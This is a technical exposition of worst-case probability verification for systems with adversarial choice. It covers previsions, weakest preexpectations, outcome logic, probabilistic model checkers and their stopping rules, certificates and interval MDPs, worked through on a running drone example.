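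The idea of the proof can be pictured on a graph with payoffs on the horizontal axis and their values on the vertical axis. Each linear prevision is a straight line, and the supremum of a family of straight lines is a convex curve. Conversely, given a convex curve, we can draw every straight line that stays on or below it. By the Hahn–Banach theorem, these lines come as close as we like to any point of the curve, so their supremum is the curve itself. The hard part is showing that the lines form a set of the right topological type and that this set varies continuously with the curve.

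Conversely, the theorem implies that for every distribution outside the set, some payoff has a higher expected value under that distribution than under any in the set. Suppose that in one step the drone crashes with probability 0.025, lands with probability 0.50 and keeps flying with probability 0.475. Each probability lies between its calm value and its gusty value, so a verifier who recorded only the bounds on each separate event would accept this distribution. But it is not a mixture of calm and gusts. With a payoff of 30 for a crash, 1 for a landing and 0 for continued flight, the expected payoff is 1.25 under this distribution, 1.18 in calm and 1.17 in gusts, and any mixture of the two would give a value between 1.17 and 1.18.

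If the original set is not convex, converting it to a prevision and back gives its closed convex hull. An adversary that picks calm or gusts therefore has the same prevision as one that may also toss a coin to choose between them.

The first published version of the isomorphism, from 2017, contained a lemma with a wrong proof. Under the lemma, if a sublinear prevision F gives some payoff a value above r, then some linear prevision below F does too. The problem is with normalised previsions, which satisfy F(1 + h) = 1 + F(h) and correspond to distributions that add up to exactly 1. The 2017 version required only that the space of payoffs be locally convex, meaning that each payoff has arbitrarily small convex open neighbourhoods. For normalised sublinear previsions, the revision also requires X to be compact, to be LCS-complete, or to have payoffs that satisfy a stronger convexity condition.

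The corrected theorem is slightly less general, although Goubault-Larrecq knows of no space where the original claim fails. It still covers every locally compact space, including any finite set of states and ordinary Euclidean space. The correction does not affect the demonic case, which never needed a condition. As of November 2024, a check of the papers citing the 2017 version had found no published result that depended on the mistake, but two preprints needed correcting, including the one on weak distributive laws.

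### One step of the drone as an operator

To find the probability of an eventual crash, give a crash the payoff 1, a landing the payoff 0, and "still flying" the payoff x, where x stands for the unknown probability of a crash later on. The angelic prevision for one step then gives

F(x) = max(0.02 + 0.4x, 0.03 + 0.7x).

The worst-case crash probability in the air solves x = F(x). The second term is larger for every x from 0 to 1, so this is the equation for constant gusts, and its solution is 0.10.

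We can reach this number without algebra by starting from x = 0 and applying F repeatedly. After n applications, x is the largest probability of a crash within n steps. These values increase to a limit, and because F is Scott-continuous, it preserves such limits, so the limit is the least solution of x = F(x). Model checkers iterate the same operator, with one unknown for each state instead of the single x.

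We must take the least solution because there may be others. If we add the updraught that can hold the drone in the air forever, the equation becomes x = max(0.03 + 0.7x, x), and every x from 0.10 upwards solves it. Only the least solution, 0.10, is the crash probability. For landing, we swap the payoffs and the adversary minimises. The least solution of x = min(0.58 + 0.4x, 0.27 + 0.7x) is 0.90 without the updraught. Adding the updraught gives the minimum a third term, x, and the least solution drops to 0.

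### Weakest preexpectations

Annabelle McIver and Carroll Morgan's calculus of weakest preexpectations applies the same idea to the text of a program. In this calculus, wp(C, h) is the smallest expected payoff that program C can yield when h gives the value of each final state. The result is also a payoff, but on starting states. The square brackets below equal 1 if the condition inside them is true and 0 otherwise.

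| Program | Weakest preexpectation of h |
|---|---|
| x := e | h with e in place of x |
| C; D | wp(C, wp(D, h)) |
| C with probability p, otherwise D | p·wp(C, h) + (1 − p)·wp(D, h) |
| Demonic choice of C or D | min(wp(C, h), wp(D, h)) |
| while b do C | the least X with X = [b]·wp(C, X) + [not b]·h |

For a fixed starting state, the function that takes h to wp(C, h) is a superlinear prevision. The rule for demonic choice takes a minimum because a high payoff is good in this calculus. If h is 1 for a crash, the minimum must become a maximum.

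These rules automatically account for the order of chance and choice. In the coin game, where a correct guess has payoff 1, if the guess comes last in the program, we take the maximum over guesses first. This is 1 for either side of the coin, so averaging over the toss gives 1. If the toss comes last, we average first, which gives each guess the value 1/2, so the maximum is also 1/2. We don't need to list the adversary's plans, because the payoff at the point where it chooses still depends on everything that has already happened, so the maximum can differ from one history to the next.

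The loop rule can also confirm that a drone is safe, which the search based on the adequacy theorem could not. Suppose we guess that the crash probability in the air is at most 0.12. One pass turns this into 0.03 + 0.7 × 0.12 = 0.114, which is no larger than the guess. Since F never reverses an inequality, all the iterates that start from 0 remain below 0.12, and so does their limit. A guess of 0.09 fails because one pass raises it to 0.093. Checking a guess takes a single pass, but for a program with many variables the guess must be a function of the state, which can be hard to find.

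### Describing several outcomes at once

A preexpectation gives one number for each starting state. If a requirement limits crashes and emergency landings separately, checking it takes two calculations, and their worst cases may come from different adversaries. In principle, the results for all payoffs determine the convex set of possible outcome distributions, but writing a specification that way is impractical.

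*A Demonic Outcome Logic for Randomized Nondeterminism* (Zilberstein, Kozen and colleagues, 2025) presents a program logic whose statements describe distributions directly. A triple ⟨φ⟩ C ⟨ψ⟩ means that if the initial distribution satisfies φ, every distribution the adversary can produce by running C satisfies ψ. The assertion φ ⊕ₚ ψ describes a random split in which φ holds in a share p of the outcomes and ψ in the rest, and φ & ψ describes an adversarial choice between the two. For one pass of the drone's loop, the postcondition joins the calm and gusty distributions with &.

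The logic is compositional, so if C leads from φ to θ and D leads from θ to ψ, then C; D leads from φ to ψ. Other rules allow a program to be analysed separately on each side of an & or a ⊕ₚ and the results combined. In the coin game, if the adversary guesses first, we can prove in the logic that the guess is right with probability exactly 1/2. If the toss comes first, the postcondition is "right & wrong", which is true of every distribution and so guarantees nothing.

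The first of these proofs needs to simplify φ & φ to φ, which is not trivial. For example, the assertion "the guess is right half the time" holds whether the adversary says heads or tails, but the two sets of distributions are different, so the equation X & X = X for identical sets does not apply. Zilberstein and colleagues obtain the simplification by leaving "or" and "there exists" out of the assertion language. "Or" causes trouble because "certainly heads or certainly tails" is true of each pure outcome but false of a fair mixture, which an adversary that can randomise can always produce.

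The logic helps most with loops, where a single premise establishes both termination and the final distribution. One case study simulates a fair coin using a coin whose bias an adversary keeps changing. The proof shows that the program terminates and that heads and tails are equally likely. Preexpectations would require separate proofs that heads and tails each have probability at least 1/2. The other case studies are the Monty Hall problem and a randomised solver for logic puzzles that terminates even if an adversary picks some of its heuristics.

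### A helper and an opponent

All of this assumes that every open choice belongs to one side. Sometimes a helper can still act as well, such as a safety pilot who may overrule the drone. Suppose there are three landing pads with different crash risks. The pilot crosses one pad off the list, and the wind then forces the drone onto one of the remaining two. The pilot will cross off the riskiest pad and the wind will pick the worse of the others, so the result is the middle risk:

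F(h) = min over pairs of pads of (the larger payoff in the pair).

This F is a prevision, but it is neither sublinear nor superlinear. It is not sublinear because F is 0 when only the first pad or only the second has payoff 1, but 1 when both do. To see that it is not superlinear, take one payoff that is 1 on the first and second pads and another that is 1 on the second and third. F is 1 for each, but their sum is 1, 2 and 1 on the three pads, so F of the sum is the middle value, 1, which is less than 2.

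Goubault-Larrecq proves that every prevision, on any space, is an infimum of sublinear ones. In game terms, a player who wants a low payoff chooses first, and each option leaves a situation in which only the opponent has choices. Under mild conditions, every prevision is also a supremum of superlinear ones, which reverses the order of the players. In the landing-pad example, the wind closes one pad, the pilot picks the safer of the other two, and the result is again the middle risk. This second form holds for previsions in general exactly when the space of payoffs is locally convex, but normalised previsions need a stronger condition.

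The first result has a short proof when there is no normalisation to preserve. Let P be a prevision and h a payoff with P(h) positive and finite. For any payoff k, let G(k) be P(h) multiplied by the smallest number a for which k ≤ a·h everywhere, or infinity if there is no such a. If k ≤ a·h and k′ ≤ b·h, then k + k′ ≤ (a + b)·h, so G is sublinear. If k ≤ a·h, then P(k) ≤ a·P(h), so G is never below P. When k = h, the smallest a is 1, so G(h) = P(h). Doing this for every h (with a slight adjustment where P(h) is zero) gives a family of sublinear previsions whose infimum is P.

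Convexity no longer makes the set of options unique, though. Suppose there are two outcomes, with payoffs h(0) and h(1) and average payoff A. The minimising player chooses between max(h(0), A) and max(h(1), A), and the smaller of these is always A. Adding A as a third option therefore never changes the value, even though A is not at or above any mixture of the other two. The sets that do match previsions one to one contain every sublinear prevision that lies above the given one.

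A learned controller is the helper during training, when its actions are still undecided. After training fixes the policy, a single sublinear prevision is enough, unless a pilot or a backup controller can still intervene.

### What the 2026 tools compute

Two recent tools automate calculations of this kind for programs without unbounded loops. The first, *noDice*, finds the largest probability that a program returns a given value, where the program may toss coins, leave choices to an adversary and condition on observations. In its introductory example, a plane is about to land while a vehicle crosses the runway. At each step, the vehicle moves on with probability 0.5 or 0.75, and the adversary decides which. A sensor reports whether the vehicle is before, on or past the runway. It reports the true position 90 per cent of the time and otherwise returns one of the three at random. After it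 has reported the three positions in that order, the probability that the vehicle is still on the runway is at most about 3.6 per cent.

Conditioning on the readings breaks the backward calculation. Suppose a fair coin decides between two branches. The first returns true with probability 0.75. In the second, the adversary picks one of two options:

- with probability 0.5 the run passes an observation, and then it returns true with probability 0.5;
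- with probability 0.05 the run passes an observation, and then it returns true with probability 0.05.

Runs that fail the observation do not count. Over the whole program, the first option gives "true" with probability 0.5/0.75, or about 0.667, and the second with probability 0.37625/0.525, or about 0.717. An adversary maximizing this probability would therefore pick the second option, although it would pick the first if it considered only its own branch. The second is better because it discards nearly all the runs in the weaker branch. The best choice depends on the rest of the program. *noDice* cites a proof that rules like those of McIver and Morgan cannot be extended to cover both conditioning and open choice.

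The tool therefore first compiles the whole program into a decision diagram, a graph that tests one coin or choice at a time and merges parts that behave identically. It then converts the diagram into an MDP and computes the conditional probability on that MDP. The table compares the tool with Storm running on an MDP written directly from the same program.

| Program | States, direct MDP | States, compiled MDP | *noDice* | Storm |
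|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runway, 45 positions and 45 readings | 1.0 million | 2,200 | 1.5 s | 8.7 s |
| Collecting 10 coupons, open choice of bowl | 4.8 million | 39,000 | 7.4 s | 26 s |
| Logic puzzle with 40 variables, half of them open | 12 trillion | 23,000 | 20 s | over 20 min |
| Packet forwarding, size 10,000 | 60,000 | 40,000 | 67 s | 0.08 s |
| Contract exchange, size 500 | 500,000 | 2,000 | 234 s | 0.3 s |

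Compilation takes nearly all of the tool's time. It is worthwhile when a state has many variables, because Storm lists the reachable combinations one by one. When two or three variables are enough, as in packet forwarding, Storm finishes while compilation is still in its early stages. The drone has only one state in the air, so Storm is faster there too. The drone's loop would also need unrolling to a fixed number of passes, and ten passes account for only 0.097 of the 0.10.

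Liell-Cock and Staton (2026), in *Imprecise Probabilistic Programming, Precisely (Functional Pearl)*, implement their named choices in IMP, a small language inside Haskell, where each open choice is a coin of unknown bias. The output is either a credal set (a closed convex set of distributions) or bounds derived from one. In one example, a robot attempts two moves towards a goal two positions away, and each succeeds with an unknown probability between 0.6 and 0.9. Setting each probability to its lowest or highest value gives four cases, and the chance of reaching the goal ranges from 0.36 to 0.81.

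With k unknown coins there are 2ᵏ such cases, and in general computing tight bounds requires this kind of growth. IMP offers two shortcuts, which err in opposite directions. Interval arithmetic needs one pass and its bounds always contain the true ones, but it doesn't track that two branches share a coin. In the urn program where both branches use the same draw, scoring red as 0, green as 10 and blue as −10 gives an expected score of exactly 0 whatever the urn contains, but interval arithmetic returns a range of −5 to 5.

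Gradient descent adjusts the unknown biases step by step to lower the score, but it can stop before it reaches the worst case, so a safety claim based on its result can overstate how safe the program is. On a family of urn programs with up to 15 colours, and so up to 13 unknown coins, it remained accurate only up to nine colours.

A second robot example shows why such output needs checking. The robot crosses a road in two moves. On each move, it goes forward with probability 0.5 to 0.8. If it doesn't go forward, it goes backward with probability 0 to 0.2. It scores 10 for reaching the far side and −10 for stopping in the middle. Liell-Cock and Staton report a worst expected score of 4.5 from gradient descent, but this does not follow from the program as printed. If the robot goes forward with probability 0.5 each time and never backward, it reaches the far side with probability 0.25 and stops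 in the middle with probability 0.5, for an expected score of −2.5.

### Putting a neural policy into the calculation

None of these demonstrations involves a trained controller. The benchmarks for *noDice* contain no neural policy, the robots in IMP follow a few lines of code, and the case studies in Demonic Outcome Logic are a puzzle, a coin protocol and a solver.

Nothing in the mathematics excludes a network. In a program, the policy is an assignment, a := π(s), and the rule for assignments puts π(s) wherever the payoff mentions a. If the states can be listed, this takes one run of the network per state, and what remains is the operator for the induced model,

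x_s = max over w of Σ P(s, π(s), w, s′) · x_s′, summing over all s′,

with x_s = 1 in unsafe states. The size of the network affects only the cost of filling in the actions.

Keeping the calculation symbolic, so that one formula covers many states, is much harder. After the substitution, the formula contains the entire network, and each further pass through the loop adds another copy. A tool based on decision diagrams would also need the network's arithmetic expressed as a boolean formula over bits, which could be enormous even for a small network.

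## How model checkers compute worst-case probabilities

A probabilistic model checker does the whole backward calculation automatically if the model has few enough states to list. *Tools at the Frontiers of Quantitative Verification* (Andriushchenko, Bork and colleagues, 2024) describes 19 tools for probabilistic and timed models, including the model checkers PRISM, Storm and mcsta.

### From a model description to an answer

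The user first describes the model in a small programming language. In PRISM's language, which Storm also reads, the drone looks like this:

```
mdp
module drone
  s : [0..2] init 0;   // 0 flying, 1 landed, 2 crashed
  [calm]  s=0 -> 0.02:(s'=2) + 0.58:(s'=1) + 0.40:(s'=0);
  [gusty] s=0 -> 0.03:(s'=2) + 0.27:(s'=1) + 0.70:(s'=0);
  [done]  s>0 -> true;
endmodule
```

Each line that starts with square brackets gives an action's name, the condition under which it is available, and the probabilities of its results. The query `Pmax=? [ F s=2 ]` computes the largest probability, over all adversaries, of eventually reaching a state where s is 2.

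The checker then builds the list of states. It starts from the initial state, computes every successor under every action, and repeats this for each new successor. For the drone, it finds three states. Volk and colleagues use the children's game Orchard, in which players try to pick all the fruit before a raven arrives. Their model has 90 states with two trees of two fruits each, and about 22,500 with the full four trees of four. If a variable can grow without limit, the search never ends unless the tool caps the number of states.

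Next, the checker finds the states whose probability is exactly 0 or 1. This takes only a search of the graph of possible moves, because the sizes of the transition probabilities don't matter. No path leads from "landed" to a crash, so its probability is 0, and the probability for "crashed" is 1. Sometimes this search answers the whole query. In the small MDP from Parker's slides, the adversary can repeat the gentler action until it reaches the target, so the search returns 1 without any arithmetic.

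Each remaining state gets the same one-step equation as before, called the Bellman equation. For the drone, this is x = max(0.02 + 0.4x, 0.03 + 0.7x), which gives x = 0.10. The checker can also report an optimal adversary by noting which action attains the maximum in each state; here it is "gusty".

### Requirements that depend on the past

Whether the drone has crashed depends only on its present state, but other requirements involve earlier events. For example, the drone might have to wait for radio clearance before it lands. Engineers write these requirements in linear temporal logic (LTL), which has operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until".

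The checker translates the formula into an automaton, a small machine that follows the run and records only what is needed to evaluate the formula. Here it records whether clearance has arrived. The checker then builds the product, an MDP whose states each pair a drone state with an automaton state. Checking the requirement is again a reachability problem, because the drone violates it by reaching the pair "landed, no clearance".

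If clearance arrives with probability 0.5 at the start of each step, the equation for a drone that is flying without clearance is

x = max(0.5 × (0.58 + 0.4x), 0.5 × (0.27 + 0.7x)).

The solution is 0.3625, which the adversary attains by always choosing calm air, since that brings the drone down sooner. The same wind can therefore be the worst case for one requirement and the best case for another.

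Some formulas, such as "the drone returns to its base again and again", describe behavior over an infinite run. For these, the checker searches the product for sets of states where the run can stay forever while satisfying the formula, and computes the probability of reaching one of them. Kwiatkowska and colleagues report that the complexity of the whole procedure is polynomial in the size of the MDP but doubly exponential in the size of the formula.

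### When to stop iterating

By default, PRISM and Storm solve the Bellman equation by value iteration. For the drone, the iteration starts at 0 and gives 0.03, 0.051, 0.0657 and so on. These values approach 0.10 but never reach it, so the checker needs a stopping rule.

For years, model checkers usually stopped iterating when the values barely changed. This works for the drone, where the remaining error is always about 2.3 times the latest change, but it can fail in a model with much shorter time steps. Suppose that in each step the drone crashes with probability 0.0000001, lands with probability 0.0000009 and otherwise keeps flying. The eventual risk is still 0.10, but a checker that stops when the change falls below one in a million stops after the first iteration and reports 0.0000001. Requiring the change to be less than a millionth of the current value is better, but the checker then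 stops after about 693,000 iterations and reports 0.05, half the true risk.

*Sound Value Iteration* (2018) notes that stopping too early affects practical benchmarks as well as invented ones. Hartmanns, Junges and colleagues (2026) show how large the error can be with an invented example in *The revised practitioner’s guide to MDP model checking algorithms*. A run starts in the middle of a line, with a winning state at one end and a losing state at the other. The adversary can walk outwards, but each step after the first sends it back to the start with probability 1/2. It can also jump to either end with equal odds. When each end is 20 steps from the start, the true minimum and maximum probabilities of winning are 1/3 and 2/3. With the old stopping rule, both Storm and mcsta returned 0.247 and 0.500. Jumping looks best at first, and the advantage of walking takes many iterations to reach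 the starting state.

Interval iteration fixes the problem by running a second sequence from above, starting at 1 in every undecided state, as if every unfinished run would crash.

| Iterations | Lower bound | Upper bound | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.03 | 0.73 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 0.051 | 0.541 | 0.49 |
| 3 | 0.0657 | 0.4087 | 0.343 |
| 39 | 0.0999999 | 0.1000008 | 0.0000009 |

The true value always lies between the two bounds, so the checker can stop when the gap is small enough. For the drone, the gap after n iterations is 0.7ⁿ, which first falls below one in a million at n = 39. A yes-or-no question may need fewer iterations. If the limit is 12 per cent, the upper bound falls below it after 11 iterations and proves the drone safe.

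*A Formally Verified IEEE 754 Floating-Point Implementation of Interval Iteration for MDPs* (Kohlen, Schäffeler and colleagues, 2025) proves a general limit on the number of iterations needed. Let η be the smallest transition probability in the model, and let I be a number of steps within which every run has some chance of ending, whatever the adversary does. After n · I iterations, the gap is at most (1 − η^I)ⁿ. For the drone, η is 0.02 and I is 1, so the theorem guarantees a gap below one in a million after 684 iterations, although 39 are enough. In the model with very short steps, interval iteration actually needs about 13.8 million iterations.

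*Sound Value Iteration* proposes a faster way to get an upper bound. Alongside the probability of a crash within k steps, it computes the probability that the run is still undecided after k steps. In the model with short steps, these probabilities are 0.0000001 and 0.999999 after one step, and every undecided run is back in the state where it started. The total crash probability x therefore satisfies x = 0.0000001 + 0.999999x, which immediately gives x = 0.10. With many states, the same reasoning gives bounds instead of an exact value.

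### End components

Interval iteration fails if the adversary can keep a run going forever. With the updraught that holds the drone in the air, the upper sequence starts at max(0.42, 0.73, 1) = 1 and stays there. The lower sequence still climbs to 0.10, so the gap never falls below 0.9.

An end component is a set of states, together with some of their actions, in which the adversary can keep the system forever and move it from any state to any other. For the drone, the state "flying" with the action "updraught" is an end component. If the wind could push the drone back and forth between the two sides of the pad without bringing it down, those two positions and the wind's actions there would form a larger one.

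The checker must collapse these components before it iterates. To compute a maximum probability, it merges each component into a single state and deletes the actions that only lead back into it. Merging is safe because the adversary can move freely among the states, so they all have the same value. Deleting the updraught is safe because waiting cannot increase the eventual risk of a crash. For a minimum, such as the smallest probability of landing, the adversary does best by staying in the component forever, so every state in it gets the value 0.

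End components also make it harder to report an optimal adversary. Once the checker has computed the value 0.10, "updraught" attains the maximum in the Bellman equation just as "gusty" does, but an adversary that always chose "updraught" would never crash the drone. The checker must therefore pick an action that both attains the maximum and makes progress towards the target.

### Comparing the algorithms

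Policy iteration is another way to solve the Bellman equation. The "policy" here is the adversary's rule. The algorithm fixes an adversary, solves the resulting linear equations, and switches to a better action wherever there is one. If we start with constant calm, the crash probability is 0.033. One gusty step followed by calm would raise it to 0.03 + 0.7 × 0.033 = 0.053, so the algorithm switches to gusts and gets 0.10. Going back to calm for one step would give only 0.06, so it stops.

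Linear programming turns each action into a constraint and finds the smallest values that satisfy them all. For the drone, it minimises x subject to x ≥ 0.02 + 0.4x and x ≥ 0.03 + 0.7x. The constraints simplify to x ≥ 0.033 and x ≥ 0.10, so the answer is 0.10. Linear programming is the only known approach whose running time is polynomial in the worst case, since value iteration and policy iteration can both take exponential time.

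Optimistic value iteration iterates from below, guesses an upper bound slightly above the current value, and checks the guess by applying the equation to it once. After 15 iterations, the drone's lower value is 0.09953. Adding 0.0001 gives a guess of 0.09963. Applying the equation raises this to 0.09974, so the guess fails and the iteration continues. After 20 iterations, the guess is 0.10002. Applying the equation lowers this slightly, which proves that the guess is an upper bound.

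Hartmanns and colleagues ran the algorithms on 80 benchmark models with a limit of 15 minutes each. They chose models for which at least one algorithm needed more than 5 seconds and at least one needed less than 120.

| Method | Tool | Correct | Wrong | No result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value iteration, old stopping rule | Storm | 74 | 5 | 1 |
| Value iteration, old stopping rule | mcsta | 72 | 7 | 1 |
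| Interval iteration | Storm | 77 | 0 | 3 |
| Optimistic value iteration | Storm | 77 | 0 | 3 |
| Policy iteration, exact arithmetic | Storm | 50 | 0 | 30 |
| Linear programming, Gurobi solver | Storm | 47 | 1 | 32 |
| Linear programming, exact SoPlex solver | Storm | 10 | 0 | 70 |

An answer counts as wrong if its relative error exceeds 0.1 per cent. Nine of the models have no reference answer, so an error on those would go unnoticed. The old stopping rule was the fastest, but it gave a wrong answer on roughly one model in fifteen. Linear programming did poorly despite its better worst-case guarantee. It does better if the checker splits the model into parts that depend on each other in only one direction and solves them in order. With that change, and on different hardware, Gurobi solved about 60 of the models.

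Hartmanns and colleagues recommend optimistic value iteration as a default but find no method that is best in all cases. On 200 models from a runtime-monitoring application, where many transitions lead back to the start, methods based on value iteration did clearly worse than policy iteration or linear programming. Storing the states in a random order also made value iteration two to eight times slower.

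Methods that are exact in theory can fail in practice. On the line with a winning and a losing end, policy iteration with ordinary arithmetic was correct only up to length 20, and each linear programming solver failed beyond some length between 18 and 34. These solvers treat a constraint as satisfied if it is violated by less than some tolerance. Tightening Gurobi's tolerance from one in a million to one in a billion raised the longest length it solved correctly from 18 to 28, but for every tolerance there is a length at which it fails. If policy iteration solves its linear equations only approximately, a small error can make it miss a better action and stop at an adversary with value 0.1 when the true maximum is 0.5.

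QComp, a friendly competition between such tools, handled these differences with separate tracks. In the 2020 edition, one track required a relative error of at most one in a million every time, while another aimed for one in a thousand and allowed tools to miss that target sometimes (Hartmanns, 2021, *Competing with Probabilities*).

### Errors in the checker itself

A correct algorithm can still have a faulty implementation. On the 80 models, interval iteration gave no wrong answers in Storm but 12 in mcsta. Hartmanns and colleagues suspect bugs in the code that collapses end components. Kohlen and colleagues report that mcsta's interval iteration for expected rewards, such as the average time until landing, never converges on some inputs. They also mention a small omission in the published pseudocode for sound value iteration, which causes problems on only one of the 78 models in a standard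 benchmark set.

Rounding can also cause errors. Computers usually store numbers in floating-point form, with about 16 significant digits, and round each result to the nearest number they can represent. This can push a lower bound above the true value or an upper bound below it. Directed rounding prevents this by always rounding lower bounds down and upper bounds up, although rounding may still stop the two bounds from getting as close as the user asked.

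Kohlen and colleagues built a version of interval iteration that rules out both programming mistakes and rounding errors. Using Isabelle/HOL, a proof assistant that checks every step of a mathematical proof, they first proved the algorithm correct for real numbers. They then made the algorithm more concrete one part at a time, for example by replacing lists with arrays and real numbers with directed floating-point arithmetic, and proved that each replacement preserved the guarantee. The result is low-level code for the LLVM compiler, with a proof that its two outputs always enclose the true probability.

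The theorem doesn't guarantee that the floating-point bounds get close to each other, but the verified code reached a gap of one in a million on all 49 benchmark instances, which had between 1 million and 100 million states. It was about as fast as mcsta's two unverified versions and used about 20 per cent more memory than the standard one. The proof covers reachability probabilities but not expected rewards, where mcsta's divergence occurred. The code that reads the model, builds the states and collapses the end components is also unverified.

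### Certificates for a separate checker

One can also check each answer instead of verifying the model checker itself. *Fixed Point Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs* (Chatterjee, Quatmann and colleagues, 2025) ext ​ends Storm to output, with each result, a certificate that a much simpler program can check.

The certificate for an upper bound on a worst-case failure probability is one number per state. The checking program applies the Bellman equation once to these numbers and confirms that none of them increases. The same test proved that the drone's crash probability is at most 0.12, and it remains valid when there are end components.

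A lower bound needs more than an inequality. With the updraught, the guess x = 0.5 satisfies x ≤ max(0.02 + 0.4x, 0.03 + 0.7x, x), but the crash probability is only 0.10. The certificate therefore also gives each state a rank, which limits the number of steps on some path to the target. This path may use only actions whose expected value is at least the claimed bound. For a claim of 0.5, only the updraught meets this condition, and it never leads to a crash, so no finite rank exists and the certificate fails. For a claim of 0.0999, gusts also meet the condition and can crash the drone in one step, so the rank is 1 and the certificate is valid.

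The checking program uses exact fractions, so a rounding error in the last digit can invalidate a certificate. Ordinary interval iteration produced many invalid certificates. Chatterjee and colleagues combined directed rounding with smoothing, which replaces each new value with 5 per cent of the old value plus 95 per cent of the new one. Smoothing keeps the bounds moving steadily, so small rounding errors are less likely to reverse the bounds' direction.

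Producing certificates usually took up to twice as long as ordinary exact policy iteration, and 1.5 to 4 times as long as ordinary interval iteration. Storm solved and certified 396 of 447 benchmark instances with at least one of these methods. With a 15-minute limit, it usually finished within a minute on models with up to 100,000 states and usually ran out of time on those with more than 10 million.

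Chatterjee and colleagues also used Isabelle to produce a verified checking program. Running it after exact policy iteration roughly doubled the total time and caused some more failures, mainly because reading the files is slow. Here too, no proof covers the translation from the model description to the MDP. But certificates let developers keep changing the model checker without redoing any proofs, and in Storm, certificates helped to find bugs during development.

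### State explosion

Model checkers can handle millions of states. In the 2023 edition of QComp, Andriushchenko and colleagues timed tools listing all the states of 229 benchmark models on a machine with 128 gigabytes of memory. For 25 models, every tool either failed to finish within 30 minutes or did not support the model. Storm's standard engine listed the states of 202 of the other 204. A parallel version of another tool, Momba, was on average 9.1 times as fast as its sequential version on a 16-core processor.

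But the number of states grows exponentially with the number of variables. A model with 20 variables that take 10 values each has up to 10²⁰ states. Storing an 8-byte number for each state would take 800 million terabytes. At a trillion updates per second, one iteration would take about three years, and the drone's 39 iterations would take more than a century. A machine with 128 gigabytes of memory could store one number per state for 10 such variables but not for 11, and even with 10 it would have almost no room for the transitions. Faster hardware therefore lets a model checker handle very few additional variables.

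Many of those combinations may be unreachable, and a checker that explores from the initial state never lists them. When too many remain, a decision diagram, the kind of graph that *noDice* compiles programs into, can describe many states at once. The set of states in which the first variable is below 5 contains half of the 10²⁰ combinations, but its diagram needs to test only that variable. Similar diagrams can store transition probabilities and the values in the Bellman equation. They stay small when large groups of states behave alike, but not when nearly every state has a different value.

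QComp 2023 compared the two representations on stochastic games, where a helper and an opponent both have choices. PRISM-games extends PRISM, and Tempest extends Storm. The table gives the seconds taken to build and solve each game, with a limit of 10 minutes and 8 gigabytes. None of these runs guaranteed the accuracy of its answer.

| Game | States | PRISM-games, states listed | PRISM-games, decision diagrams | Tempest, states listed |
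|---|---|---|---|---|
| safe_nav | 17.1 million | over 600 | 111 | over 600 |
| investors | 14.6 million | out of memory | 63 | 171 |
| avoid | 1.4 million | over 600 | 241 | 13 |
| ManyMec | 30,002 | 161 | 263 | 17 |

Decision diagrams were the only approach that worked on the largest game, but on two of the others Tempest was more than 15 times as fast without them.

Partial exploration saves work by ignoring states that barely affect the result. The checker simulates runs and updates the lower and upper bounds only in the states it visits, leaving them at 0 and 1 everywhere else. *Value Iteration for Long-run Average Reward in Markov Decision Processes* (2017) cites bounded real-time dynamic programming as one such method, which explores only a fraction of the states. If the drone has less than a one-in-a-million chance of ever entering some region, that region can add at most one in a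 million to the crash probability, even if every run that enters it ends in a crash.

A model checker can leave a region unexplored only if the chance of entering it is small under every adversary. A region that the drone almost never reaches in calm air still needs exploring if a steady crosswind can push the drone there. Hartmanns and colleagues cite comparisons in which partial exploration sped up the calculation on some models and slowed it down on others, depending on the models' structure.

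## Transition probabilities known only within bounds

The calculations above treat numbers such as 0.02 and 0.70 as exact, but engineers estimate them from test flights or simulations. Computing a risk to six decimal places does not correct an error in the second decimal place of an input. A robust MDP allows for such errors by replacing the transition function P with a set 𝒫 of transition functions, called the uncertainty set, from which the adversary may pick any member.

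### The worst distribution inside the bounds

In an interval MDP, every transition has a lower bound L and an upper bound U. From state s under action a, the adversary may pick any distribution p with

L(s, a, s′) ≤ p(s′) ≤ U(s, a, s′) for every s′, and Σ p(s′) = 1.

Write 𝒫(s, a) for the set of these distributions. For a trained policy π, the worst-case failure probabilities then satisfy

x_s = max over p in 𝒫(s, π(s)) of Σ p(s′) · x_s′,

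with x_s = 1 in unsafe states. Value iteration still works, but every update now contains a small optimisation problem. There are infinitely many distributions to choose from, yet sorting is enough to find the worst. Suilen and colleagues give the procedure for an adversary that minimises a reward. For a failure probability, the order reverses:

1. Sort the successors from worst to best by their current values.
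2. Give each successor its lower bound, and call the probability that is still missing from the total of 1 the budget.
3. Go down the list, raising each successor to its upper bound until the budget runs out.

The last successor to receive anything may end up between its bounds. Moving probability from a better successor to a worse one always raises the failure probability, so the result is the worst possible once no such move remains.

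Suppose a verifier is given only bounds instead of the calm and gusty distributions. In each step the drone crashes with probability 0.02 to 0.03, lands with probability 0.27 to 0.58 and flies on with probability 0.40 to 0.70. The lower bounds add up to 0.69, which leaves 0.31 of probability to assign. The worst case assigns as much as the bounds allow to the outcomes with the highest values first. A crash has value 1, flying on has value x, and landing has value 0, so the probability of a crash rises by 0.01 to 0.03, the probability of flying on rises by the other 0.30 to 0.70, and the probability of landing stays at 0.27. This is the gusty distribution, so the eventual risk is again 0.10.

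### What a box of intervals adds

The intervals don't distort that answer, but they can distort others. As in the earlier example of separate bounds, the box includes distributions that are not mixtures of calm and gusts, such as crash 0.03, land 0.57 and fly 0.40. Suppose people are still on the pad during the next step, so landing then costs 1, a crash costs 10, and flying on costs nothing. Landing now comes second in the sorted list and takes the 0.30 that previously went to flying on. The worst expected cost in the box is 10 × 0.03 + 0.57 = 0.87, but the true worst case is 0.78, which occurs in calm.

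Gusts raise the probability of a crash and lower the probability of a landing, but separate bounds on the two probabilities leave out this dependence. The resulting error is conservative, because the bounds still include every combination of probabilities the wind can produce.

A modeller could instead describe the set by its corners. The drone's true set has two corners and the box has four, but *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes*, by Bahmani, Paul and colleagues (2026), points out that the number of corners can grow exponentially with the number of successors. With 21 successors, each with a probability between 1/42 and 3/42, there are about 3.9 million corners. The sorting procedure finds the worst corner without listing the others.

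Bounds can also take convenient forms other than intervals. An L₁-MDP limits the sum of the absolute differences between each transition distribution and a reference distribution. The adversary then adds half of this limit to the probability of the worst successor and takes the same amount away from the best ones.

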